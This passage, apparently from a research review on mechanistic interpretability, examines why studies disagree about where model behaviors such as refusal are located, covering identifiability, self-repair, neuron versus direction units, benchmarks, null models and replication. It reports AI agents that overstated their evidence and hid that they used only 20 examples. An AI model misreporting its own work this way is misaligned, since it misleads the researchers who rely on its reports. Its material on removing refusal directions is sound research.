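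Steering gives more positive results than patching. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) changed the rhymes of many models by steering at the end of the preceding line. This does not contradict the patching results, because a steering vector can change a model's activations much more than the natural difference between two poems does. When Jacopin repeated the method, steering lowered the share of lines that rhymed from 60 to 30 percent in Llama 3.2 3B but raised it in Gemma 2 2B. Part of that difference may come from the length of the vectors, which were ten times as long in Gemma 2 2B as in the larger of the two Llama models measured.

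## When several locations explain the behavior equally well

Two teams can run the same tests on the same model and still name different locations, because several explanations can pass every test. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if only one value for it is compatible with the data. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to explanations of neural networks, calling an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets the agreed standards. Collecting more prompts of the same kind reduces sampling error, but it does not help when explanations are not identifiable.

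### Searching a tiny network exhaustively

Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough to test every possible circuit. Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each. They tried two strategies on it:

- "Where then what" starts with the location. Researchers look for a circuit that gives the network's answers when run alone, then work out what each neuron in it computes.
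- "What then where" starts with an algorithm. Researchers propose the steps that the network might carry out, then look for neurons that match each step. To test a match, they patch in those neurons' activations from another input and check whether the answer changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is the interchange intervention accuracy.

"Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?" searched for explanations of a network in two ways. The first search looked for circuits and then interpreted them. It found 85 circuits that reproduced the network perfectly, with an average of 536 valid interpretations each. The second search started with only two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched them. It found 159 matches with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

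One circuit can have two interpretations. For example, suppose one neuron computes $2a + b$, another computes $a + 2b$, and the output is the absolute difference between them.

| Inputs $a$, $b$ | $2a + b$ | $a + 2b$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Two interpretations of these neurons fit every row. If we count values above 1.5 as "on", each neuron copies one input, and the output is 1 when the copies differ. If we instead count the $2a + b$ neuron as on above 0.5 and the $a + 2b$ neuron as on above 2.5, the first computes "at least one input is 1", the second computes "both inputs are 1", and the output is 1 when only the first is on.

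In this example, an intervention rules out both interpretations. If we run the network on (1, 0) but copy in the $2a + b$ neuron's value from (0, 0), the two neurons have values 0 and 1, and the output is 1, but both interpretations predict 0. Interventions can eliminate explanations that observation alone can't, but all 159 matches in the trained network had passed tests of this kind.

Larger networks had more explanations. When the researchers started with circuits, increasing the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of interpretations from 38 to 910,000. When they started with algorithms, the same change raised the number of matches from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

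These counts partly reflect how easy the task is. Apart from small random noise, XOR has only four inputs, so a circuit that gave each one a random 0 or 1 would get all four right about once in 16 tries. Adding one harmless connection to a perfect circuit also adds another perfect circuit to the count. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. But when they trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

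They conclude that current tests do not guarantee a unique explanation, and that preferring the smallest circuit would not fix this. Several explanations could be acceptable as long as each one predicts the network's behavior or helps control it. A single explanation would require stricter tests, such as having to account for the components left out of the circuit. They acknowledge that large language models may not have this problem, but argue that someone would have to show why. Refusal cones suggest that large models do have it, since every direction in a cone passes the same tests.

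### A theorem about unrestricted maps

To match an algorithm to a network, researchers need a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. They usually allow only linear maps, such as rotations of the activation space. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without this limit. They proved that any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network, under five assumptions:

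- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Every layer has different activations for different inputs, so no information about the input is lost.
- In every layer, there is some activation that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The proof works because a complex enough map can compute the algorithm itself. Since each input produces a different activation, the map can identify the input from the activation and compute any variable from it. When a researcher changes the variable, the map can pick an activation that leads to the output the algorithm requires. The network only has to preserve its input and be able to produce each output, so a perfect match is almost no evidence of how the network solves the task.

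Sutter and colleagues then trained such maps. In one experiment, a small network received two pairs of items and had to detect whether the items matched in both pairs or in neither. The proposed algorithm compares the items within each pair, then compares the two results. With linear maps, the network matched this algorithm much less closely in the third layer than in the first two, but with non-linear maps the match was nearly perfect in all three. Two teams could therefore disagree about which layers represent the comparisons just because they allowed different maps.

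Non-linear maps also worked on untrained networks. In an untrained version of the same network, the most complex map was over 80 percent accurate. In untrained Pythia language models, the researchers perfectly matched an algorithm for a version of the "John and Mary" task. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but argue that a match does not have to be explanatory. In their view, a good explanation predicts what a model will do on new inputs, which a map tailored to the known inputs may fail to do. An experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this. When the test prompts used names that were absent from training, the non-linear map failed. (Geiger and colleagues also write that even multi-layer maps could not be learned, but this seems to be true of only one of the three algorithms in the experiment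 with pairs.)

Allowing only linear maps makes a match informative again, since a rotation can do much less of the computation itself. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's accuracy during training, while an eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect from the start. But this restriction assumes that models represent the relevant variables linearly. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that instead store a symbol in a vector's direction and the symbol's position in the vector's length. Geiger and colleagues know of no causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, so the assumption is reasonable there, but nobody has proved it.

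Linear maps don't guarantee a unique answer. Méloux and colleagues matched algorithms to neurons or groups of neurons without rotating the activation space, and still found many perfect matches. Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even these maps can learn part of the task.

### How later components compensate for ablation

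The backup heads in the "John and Mary" task are an example of self-repair, in which later components compensate for an ablated one and make it look less important than it was.

In the original study of that circuit, *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues ablated all three main heads that copy the right name, and the logit difference fell by only about 5 percent.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in factual recall as well, in a 7-billion-parameter model, and named it the Hydra effect. When they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer compensated. Late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the most likely token, also lowered it less. The developers had trained this model without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so self-repair does not require training with parts missing.

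In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads in several model families on ordinary text. Self-repair varied greatly between prompts. It was usually incomplete, but on some prompts it more than made up for the loss. The rescaling of the residual stream just before the model computes its logits accounted for part of the repair and could offset up to 30 percent of a head's direct effect.

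Rescaling can partly compensate for removing a head, even if no other component changes. Suppose the final stream is (3, 4), and the score for the right answer is the first entry divided by the vector's length, or 3/5 = 0.60. One head contributed (1, 0). If the length stayed at 5, removing that head would lower the score to 2/5 = 0.40. But the remaining vector, (2, 4), is only about 4.47 long, so the score is 0.45, and rescaling has offset about a quarter of the loss.

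Self-repair can lead two teams to different conclusions about the same head. Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit for the right answer, and later neurons subtract half of whatever it adds. A team that measures what the head writes to the residual stream will report an effect of 2, while a team that ablates it will report 1. Both are correct, because the first number is the head's direct contribution and the second is what the model loses without it. Researchers can measure the direct contribution by ablation if they hold later components at their original activations.

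Researchers would have to ablate a main head and its backup together to see that the model needs at least one of them, as with any two components that can each produce a behavior alone.

### Modular addition: the clock and the pizza

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock, where 10 + 5 = 3. Researchers have disagreed about how networks learn to do it, even in networks small enough that they can examine every weight.

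In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer that added numbers modulo 113. It represented each number $a$ as a point on several circles, at angle $wa$, where $w$ is the angle between neighboring numbers and differs from circle to circle. They concluded that the network added the angles using trigonometric identities such as

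$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

It then gave each possible answer $c$ a score proportional to $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is highest when $c$ is the correct sum.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this the clock algorithm and reported that some networks use another one. The pizza algorithm starts with the midpoint between the two numbers' points on the circle. The direction from the center to this midpoint gives half the sum, and doubling the angle gives the full sum. But the midpoint is closer to the center when the two numbers are further apart, so the score becomes

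$$\big|\cos\big(w(a-b)/2\big)\big| \, \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

On a 12-hour clock, the right answers would score as follows:

| Sum | Clock algorithm | Pizza algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 + 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 5 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 9 + 3 | 1 | 0 |

The pizza algorithm fails on 9 + 3 because the two numbers are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the center of the circle. With a prime modulus such as 113, no two numbers are exactly opposite, and a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually closer together on another. A network can therefore get every answer right by combining several circles.

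The clock and pizza algorithms both put the inputs on circles and can give correct answers, so neither the input representation nor the accuracy distinguishes them. Zhong and colleagues instead tested whether the score for the right answer depended on the distance between the two inputs, which happens only in the pizza algorithm. They also tested whether a small change to either input's vector affected the output in the same way. It does in the pizza algorithm, because only the sum of the two vectors matters, whereas the clock algorithm multiplies their entries.

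Networks whose attention was fixed to weight both inputs equally behaved like the pizza algorithm, while networks with ordinary attention behaved more like the clock algorithm. Some networks fell in between, and others ran several algorithms in parallel. Small changes in architecture or starting weights could change which algorithm a network learned.

Later work proposed that these networks are more alike than their two names suggest. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes one scheme in which each group of neurons narrows down the possible answers and the groups together single out one. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (2025), the same researchers studied all the neurons for each circle together rather than individually. They found equivalent representations in networks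 with fixed attention and in those with learned attention, and concluded that both use the same algorithm.

The two sides were partly describing the networks at different levels of detail. The networks can share an algorithm at the level of groups of neurons even if their detailed calculations differ. But the later work also disputes the claim that changing the attention produces a different circuit. Researchers could test that claim directly because they had access to every weight, but they still had to decide which differences are large enough to make two algorithms distinct.

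### Neurons, directions and learned features

Researchers also disagree about which units to use to describe a location. Early work on image models looked at single neurons, but some of these seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and the leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. Neurons can also be polysemantic for other reasons (*superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*). If superposition is common, single neurons are the wrong units, and researchers need sparse autoencoders or similar methods to find the right ones.

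Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), rejects this view. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire who helped find the original evidence for superposition, now thinks the field misread it. In preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B that treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, about 90 percent had one main function and another 7 percent had two related functions.

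These percentages depend on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might count these as unrelated jobs, while someone who had watched it develop would see one job that had grown. The percentages also depend on how many weak activations researchers include. Cammarata acknowledges both problems and treats the 90 percent figure as a rough guide.

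*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, provides more systematic evidence from one mixture-of-experts model. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of expert neuron activations to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 percent. Given short descriptions of the neurons, a language model could tell with 95 percent accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, though the comparison was with random text, which is a fairly easy test. The researchers also acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic.

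Even if most neurons have one job, a behavior may involve a great many of them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous team inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons 23 models needed per token to keep the increase in error at 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent as the models grew, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. These results are compatible with Cammarata's claim about what single neurons do, but they suggest that listing the neurons behind a prediction becomes harder in larger models, even if each neuron is easy to understand.

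Whether a neuron looks polysemantic also depends on whether researchers examine what activates it or what it adds to the residual stream. Earlier studies mostly examined what activates neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what they add. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, although these inputs have little in common. In the cases the paper sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

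They also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that each fact depends on two to five "knowledge neurons", but it fits the view that facts are spread over many neurons, each of which can still be understood on its own.

The best unit of analysis may differ between networks. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an older image model, the main directions of variation explained the activations better than single neurons did. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) compared neurons with directions in small recurrent networks trained on several tasks. They looked for two sets of neurons, or two sets of directions,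 where removing each set harmed a different task and spared the other, and they scored how cleanly the two tasks separated.

| Unit | Networks with softplus neurons | Networks with tanh neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Directions found by rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Directions found by a more flexible linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Softplus and tanh are functions that turn a neuron's input into its activation. In the tanh networks, a team that ablated neurons would conclude that the two tasks share parts, while a team that ablated directions would conclude that the tasks use largely separate parts. This can happen when, across two neurons, one task uses the direction (1, 1) and the other uses (1, −1). Each neuron then contributes to both tasks, so removing either neuron harms both, but removing either direction harms only one.

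In transformers, it also matters which part of the model a claim is about. The studies by Cammarata, by Tigges and colleagues, and by Shone and Dunlap concern neurons inside MLPs, whereas most work on refusal and truth concerns directions in the residual stream. *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) argues that concepts share space in the residual stream but not among MLP neurons. If this is right, describing the residual stream requires directions, even if MLPs can be described in terms of neurons.

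The two descriptions can also refer to the same computation. Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector $w_i$ to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation $a_i$. The MLP's total contribution along a direction $d$ is therefore

$$\sum_i a_i \,(w_i \cdot d)$$

If 50 neurons each add 0.1 along the refusal direction, together they add 5. One team could attribute refusal to that single direction and another to the 50 neurons, and both would be right.

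Experiments have not shown that one unit is always better. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model's computations about as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. A team's preference would therefore depend on whether it compared them by steering or by detection.

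## What a replication would need to do to settle a dispute

A second team can replicate a study by rerunning its code, repeating it on new prompts or models, or testing its claim with another method. In the disputes over refusal, truth and factual recall, the second team often changed the prompts, the model and the method together, so readers could not tell which change mattered.

### Four kinds of replication

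| What the second team does | Conflict it can resolve | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Reruns the original code on the original prompts | Whether the published numbers follow from the published method | Whether the code does what the paper describes |
| Repeats the study on new prompts | Whether the result depended on the sample | Whether it depended on the model or the procedure |
| Repeats the study on new models | Whether the result is general | Whether the first team was right about its own model |
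| Tests the claim with another method, on the same model and prompts | Whether the result came from the method | Which method is right, if they measure different things |

Rerunning code is the narrowest of these, but it can reveal choices that a paper leaves out. An AI agent studying how GPT-2 completes acronyms reported a correlation of 0.66 as evidence for its circuit. A rerun gave 0.72, because the agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so. A rerun can't reveal an error in the code, such as the faulty head ablation that Huang found.

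New prompts from the same template test for sampling error, while prompts from a different kind of text test how far the claim extends. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which researchers found a refusal feature using chat-formatted text, but it did not carry over to ordinary web text in the same model. That failure limits the claim to chats without refuting it. Similarly, a failure on new models doesn't refute a claim about the original model, which is why Jacopin did not claim to have refuted the poetry-planning result.

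Testing the claim with another method is the most demanding kind of replication, but it helps only if both methods measure the same thing. A probe and an ablation can give different results for the same layer without either result being wrong.

Even a successful replication can reproduce a mistake. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent explain the components of six published circuits and compared its explanations with the published ones. Earlier researchers had labeled one attention head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", but on 150 ordinary texts the head attended most to the previous token only 42 percent of the time. It may behave more consistently on the "John and Mary" prompts that the label came from. Still, an agent that rejected the label would have been marked wrong, even though its description may have been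 better. The model behind the agent, Claude Opus 4.1, also showed signs of having memorized at least one of the published analyses. An AI system's agreement with a well-known paper is therefore weaker evidence than agreement from someone who had never read it.

### Tests with known answers

When two methods give conflicting results about a large model, researchers can test both on a network whose mechanism they already know, because the large model has no known answer to check them against.

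*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a program into the weights of a transformer. Steps that treat each token separately become MLPs, and steps that move information between tokens become attention heads. In the transformer for the program that Miller and colleagues used, which computes the fraction of x's, an MLP marks every x with a 1, and an attention head then averages the marks. The residual stream has 14 entries: 12 for the input, one for the marks and one for the fraction. Researchers can therefore check whether a method finds the right MLP, head and entries. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) supplies 121 such programs with their compiled weights.

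The main objection is that compiled transformers are very unlike trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, point out that most of the weights and activations in compiled transformers are zero, and that no two concepts share space in them. A method could do well on such a network and fail on a real one, or the reverse. Lindner and colleagues themselves call these tests "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

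Making a compiled network more realistic can invalidate the known answer about how it works. When Lindner and colleagues compressed a number-sorting transformer into a smaller residual stream, it still sorted almost perfectly, but the program no longer described exactly what the network did. Its layer outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals, and it seemed to store the target position as a single number, whereas the original network had used a separate entry for each possible position.

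Gupta and colleagues tried to combine realism with a known answer by training ordinary networks to follow a given circuit. During training, they copied activations from one input into another. The output had to change as the circuit predicted if the activation belonged to the circuit, and stay the same otherwise. They trained 86 such networks, most of them on circuits from compiled programs. In 11 tasks, these networks responded to ablation more like normally trained networks than the compiled networks did. But each network performs a single task, so there is little pressure for concepts to share space. The network for the "John and Mary" task is also smaller than GPT-2 small, with 6 layers of 4 heads rather than 12 layers of 12.

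The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, *MIB*, uses a network of this kind alongside four ordinary language models. For the ordinary models, it scores how closely circuits of many sizes reproduce the full model's behavior. If $m$ is the logit difference, $N$ the full model, $\varnothing$ the model with everything ablated, and $C_k$ the circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the edges, then

$$f(C_k) = \frac{m(C_k) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{performance} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{distance} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

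High performance means the circuits strongly favor the right answer. A distance of 0 means they match the full model at every circuit size. For the network with the known circuit, the benchmark instead reports the AUROC for telling edges inside the circuit from edges outside it.

| Method for scoring edges | Distance, GPT-2 small | AUROC, known circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Patching every edge exactly | 0.02 | 0.28 |
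| EAP with values from a paired prompt | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| EAP with average values | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| EAP-IG, applied to activations | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.44 |

Exact patching was the best method on GPT-2 small but did worse than random scores on the known circuit. The benchmark's creators suggest that they may have used too few examples for this slow method, and note that testing each edge alone can miss edges that matter only in combination. The table compares two networks, and only one has a known answer. Random scores should average 0.5, so their 0.44 suggests that small differences in this column mean little. Still, a method can find a circuit that reproduces one model's behavior almost perfectly and rank another network's edges in nearly the wrong order.

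### The 2025 shared task

The organizers of BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, used the same benchmark for an open competition. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. One team averaged the scores of four existing methods. Another kept only edges whose effect had the same sign in repeated samples of the prompts, and also changed how it selected edges. A third scored whole paths from input to output. On the "John and Mary" task, the results were:

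| Method | GPT-2 small: distance | GPT-2 small: performance | Qwen2.5 0.5B: distance | Qwen2.5 0.5B: performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, applied to inputs (existing method) | 0.03 | 1.85 | 0.02 | 1.63 |
| Average of four methods | 0.03 | 2.43 | 0.02 | 1.88 |
| Edges with consistent signs | 0.02 | 1.89 | 0.01 | 1.71 |
| Whole paths | 0.02 | 2.24 | 0.57 | 0.35 |

Arad and colleagues found no clear winner, because the best method depended on the score. Each method must also have produced different circuits for the two scores. Distance is always at least the gap between performance and 1, so circuits with a performance of 2.43 have a distance of at least 1.43, far above 0.03. So "the circuit for this task" refers to different edges depending on whether researchers want the parts that favor the right answer or the parts that reproduce the whole model, including its errors.

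The results for whole paths show the risk of testing on only one model. The whole-path method did about as well as any other on GPT-2 small, but on Qwen its distance was not far below the 0.72 measured for random circuits.

Entrants in a second part of the competition had to find where a model represents a particular variable, such as the country a city is in. The only team to enter used non-linear maps while training its method. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised average accuracy for the country from 58 to 70 percent. Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible maps can find variables the model doesn't use, so the higher score may not mean the location is more accurate.

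### Networks with nothing to find

Researchers can also test a method on a network they know lacks the mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis tested many places in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, so it found some that seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs.

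The equivalent in interpretability is a null model, a version of the network that lacks what the researchers are looking for. It can have:

- random weights throughout
- random weights in one block only
- activations rotated in a random direction
- the original weights, but shuffled labels on the data
- weights from an early point in training.

Each rules out a different explanation. Random weights in one block, for instance, test whether a result depends on what that block learned.

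Random networks can yield plausible explanations because they don't erase their input. If a review contains the word "terrible", a random layer scrambles the vector for that word but usually leaves it distinguishable from others, and a probe can learn to recognize it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three experiments, each with 100 randomized networks:

| Property | Model | Compared with guessing | Compared with randomized networks |
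|---|---|---|---|
| Tone of film reviews | BERT | Every layer is better | No layer is distinguishable |
| Part of speech | BERT | Layers throughout the model are better | Only the middle layers are better |
| Location of places | Pythia-160M | Even the first vectors are better | The last layers are better |

Part of speech may still be present outside BERT's middle layers, since much of it can be read from the words alone. The comparison with a randomized network shows only that the layers outside the middle add little that a random layer would not preserve. A paper that compared its probes with guessing could therefore place part of speech in every layer, while one that compared them with probes of a randomized network would place it in the middle.

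The test itself is simple. Run the same method on $B$ null models and count how many score at least as well as the real one. Then

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of null models that score at least as well}}{B + 1}$$

With 20 null models, a real result that beats all of them has $p = 1/21$, or about 0.048. If one null model does as well, $p$ is about 0.095.

The null model has to suit the experiment. A network with random weights never refuses anything, so removing a direction from it cannot reduce refusals. Shuffling the labels used to find the direction is more informative, because the model still refuses and only the choice of direction is arbitrary.

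The same paper distinguishes four problems: too little data, an explanation that fits poorly, several explanations that fit equally well, and a measurement that doesn't match the claim. New prompts help when there is too little data, but repeating a study doesn't help with the last two problems, however many times it is done.

Intervening on individual components can help when several explanations fit, as a small example from the paper shows. Components A and B both copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces every output, and so does one with only B, so preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie. If a researcher sets B to 1 while the input is 0, the real output becomes 1, but the circuit with only A predicts 0, which rules it out. The corresponding test on A rules out the circuit with only B, leaving only the circuit with both. Extra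 interventions don't always leave a unique answer, as the searches of XOR networks showed.

The paper asks researchers to report the following:

- the behavior, the inputs, the kinds of explanation they considered and the measure of error
- how much error remains even with the best explanation
- whether other explanations fit as well, and if so, all of them instead of one
- how much the result varies between seeds, datasets and analysis choices
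- how null models score
- whether the claim is about description, prediction or cause, and which alternatives it leaves open.

Exploratory work is exempt, since its purpose is to suggest hypotheses.

### How much current work can others repeat?

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, checked interpretability research by running it. They assessed 30 pieces of work, 20 produced by AI agents and 10 by humans. Half of the AI-produced work repeated published studies, and half addressed open questions. An automated evaluator checked each piece for coherence (whether the conclusions match the evidence), reproducibility and generalizability. The acronym study with the unmentioned 20 examples was one of the 30.

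More than 90 percent of the sample had at least one failure in reproducibility, and 80 percent had at least one in coherence. Two-thirds of the sample was AI-produced, so these are not failure rates for published human research. The standard was also strict. One failed check was enough to count work in these figures, an item passed only if it passed in three runs, and the reproducibility checks penalized redundant code as well as code that didn't work. The human-written work had serious gaps too. One repository lacked the code for a paper's probes and for its tests against attacks, and another contained a notebook that would not open.

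Some of the AI agents' conclusions contradicted their own results. One agent wrote that its evidence "strongly supports" a circuit for the "John and Mary" task, but the circuit kept −4.2 percent of the model's performance, so it slightly favored the wrong name. Bai and colleagues suspect the agent remembered the published answer.

Three of the researchers also evaluated the work by hand, taking an average of 2.2 hours per piece, and found 87 failures. The automated evaluator found 67 of these and 51 others, mostly in reproducibility and generalizability. Running the code is therefore becoming easy, but human readers still seem to help in deciding whether a conclusion follows from the evidence.

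*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) calls for shared guidelines, motivated by two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third paper later found that both were partly correct but not comparable because their methods differed. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers can post failed replications, partial results and criticism at any time. Guidelines could develop from these contributions. One early guideline for activation patching is to use several sets of prompts and report how the results vary. Lan and colleagues warn against treating a completed checklist as proof that a study is sound. The proposal is untested, and it would depend on researchers contributing work that earns them little credit.

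### A check that failed

Researchers can also keep their hopes from biasing a study by deciding in advance what would make a test invalid. Han, Kim and Jeon did this in November 2026 in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*. They studied puzzles in which Qwen3.5-4B writes out its reasoning and mentions several candidates before giving its answer. Just before the model named a wrong candidate, a probe for the next candidate was right 96.6 percent of the time, while a probe for the final answer was right 22.1 percent of the time, close to the 18.6 percent expected from guessing.

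Next, Han and colleagues steered the activations to test whether the signal the probe detects affects the model's choices. As a check, they had specified in advance that steering at the point where the model writes its answer should be able to change that answer. It changed none of 400 answers, so they declared the whole causal test uninterpretable. Steering at earlier points changed the next token in 20 of 400 cases. Without the check, they could have reported this weak effect as evidence that the probe's signal has little influence.

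They also tested whether the probe could detect a signal if there was one. When they added a weak signal for the final answer to the activations, the probe's accuracy rose to 31.7 percent. The probe could therefore detect that kind of signal, though the model may store its answer in another form.

Han and colleagues call their plan "pre-specified" rather than preregistered because the record of it is private. A preregistered plan has a public, dated copy, so readers can verify that the researchers did not change the plan after seeing the data.

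A good design for explaining a conflict can easily remain incomplete. In one case, the next candidate was easier to read than the final answer in the first setting, but the result reversed in a second setting with a different model, task and type of probe. A follow-up experiment was meant to find out why by testing two models on two tasks. On one task, the probes did not train reliably in either model, so two of the four combinations produced no valid results, and it remained unclear whether the task had caused the reversal.

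### A crossed study of refusal

A crossed design tests every combination of the choices that might explain a dispute, so it can measure how much each one matters. A simpler design varies one choice at a time. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured how such choices affect scores for how well language models describe sparse autoencoder features. On Pythia-160M, the random choice of example texts accounted for 59 percent of the variance in one score, and the type of autoencoder for less than 7 percent. Papers that compare autoencoders using different example texts may therefore mostly be comparing the texts. Average scores hardly changed between samples, but the ten best-scoring features under one sample often overlapped with those under another no more than chance would produce. A study of where a behavior is located therefore has to compare the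 locations found in each run as well as the average scores.

For refusal, the first step is to define "where". Suppose the two sides agree that it means a direction in the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, in a layer chosen on separate validation prompts. The question is then whether one such direction controls every kind of refusal, or whether different kinds need different directions. The study could cross these choices:

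| Factor | Options |
|---|---|
| Model | Two sizes from each of three families |
| Contrast set | Refusals of harmful requests, of harmless requests that sound dangerous, of requests with missing information, and of requests beyond the model's abilities, each paired with similar prompts that the model answers |
| Extraction method | Difference in means, logistic regression, gradient descent |
| Score | A keyword list, and a language model judge checked against human labels |

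For each combination of model, contrast set and method, the team would compute five directions from separate samples of prompts and 20 control directions from shuffled labels. The team would have to choose the layer for the controls in the same way, because picking the best of many layers raises any direction's score. It would test every direction on held-out prompts of all four kinds.

The team should also set validity checks in advance. If removing a direction doesn't reduce refusals of the kind it came from, the team should treat that combination as uninterpretable. Some of Joad and colleagues' directions in Gemma might have failed this check. Steering should be weak enough that the model refuses about half the time, so that the team can detect differences between directions.

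The following numbers are invented. Each is the percentage of held-out refusals of harmful requests that disappear when the team removes a direction, minus the average for the controls.

| Model and contrast set | Difference in means, keywords | Difference in means, judge | Gradient descent, keywords | Gradient descent, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, harmful requests | 80 | 74 | 84 | 78 |
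| Model A, missing information | 30 | 24 | 34 | 28 |
| Model B, harmful requests | 70 | 64 | 74 | 68 |
| Model B, missing information | 20 | 14 | 24 | 18 |

Suppose one team had published only the top left number, 80, and another only the bottom right, 18. Their results would differ by 62 points, and they could attribute the gap to any of four differences between their studies. The full table shows how much each difference contributes. Changing the contrast set lowers the result by 50 points, changing the model lowers it by 10, and using a judge lowers it by 6, while using gradient descent raises it by 4, for a net drop of 62.

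The same table gives each factor's share of the variance. A factor with two equally common options contributes the square of half its effect. The contributions are 625 for the contrast set, 25 for the model, 9 for the score and 4 for the method, so the contrast set accounts for about 94 percent of the variance.

The five samples help show which of these effects are real. Suppose results from different samples have a standard deviation of 10 points within each combination. Both scores use the same replies, so each side of a comparison between models or methods averages 20 samples, and the difference has a standard error of about 3 points. The 10-point effect of the model would then be fairly clear, but the 4-point effect of the method could easily be chance.

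An average effect can also obscure an interaction. If changing the contrast set lowered the score by 90 points in one model and 10 in the other, the average drop would still be 50, but the right conclusion would be that the answer depends on the model.

A large effect of the contrast set would explain why the papers disagree without showing which side is right. For that, the team has to compare how well each direction works on the other kinds of refusal. These numbers are also invented, and again give the percentage of refusals eliminated:

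| Direction removed | If one direction controls all kinds | If each kind has its own | If there is a shared part and specific parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same kind of refusal | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| From another kind | 78 | 6 | 40 |
| From the same kind, without the part it shares with the other three kinds | 4 | 78 | 35 |

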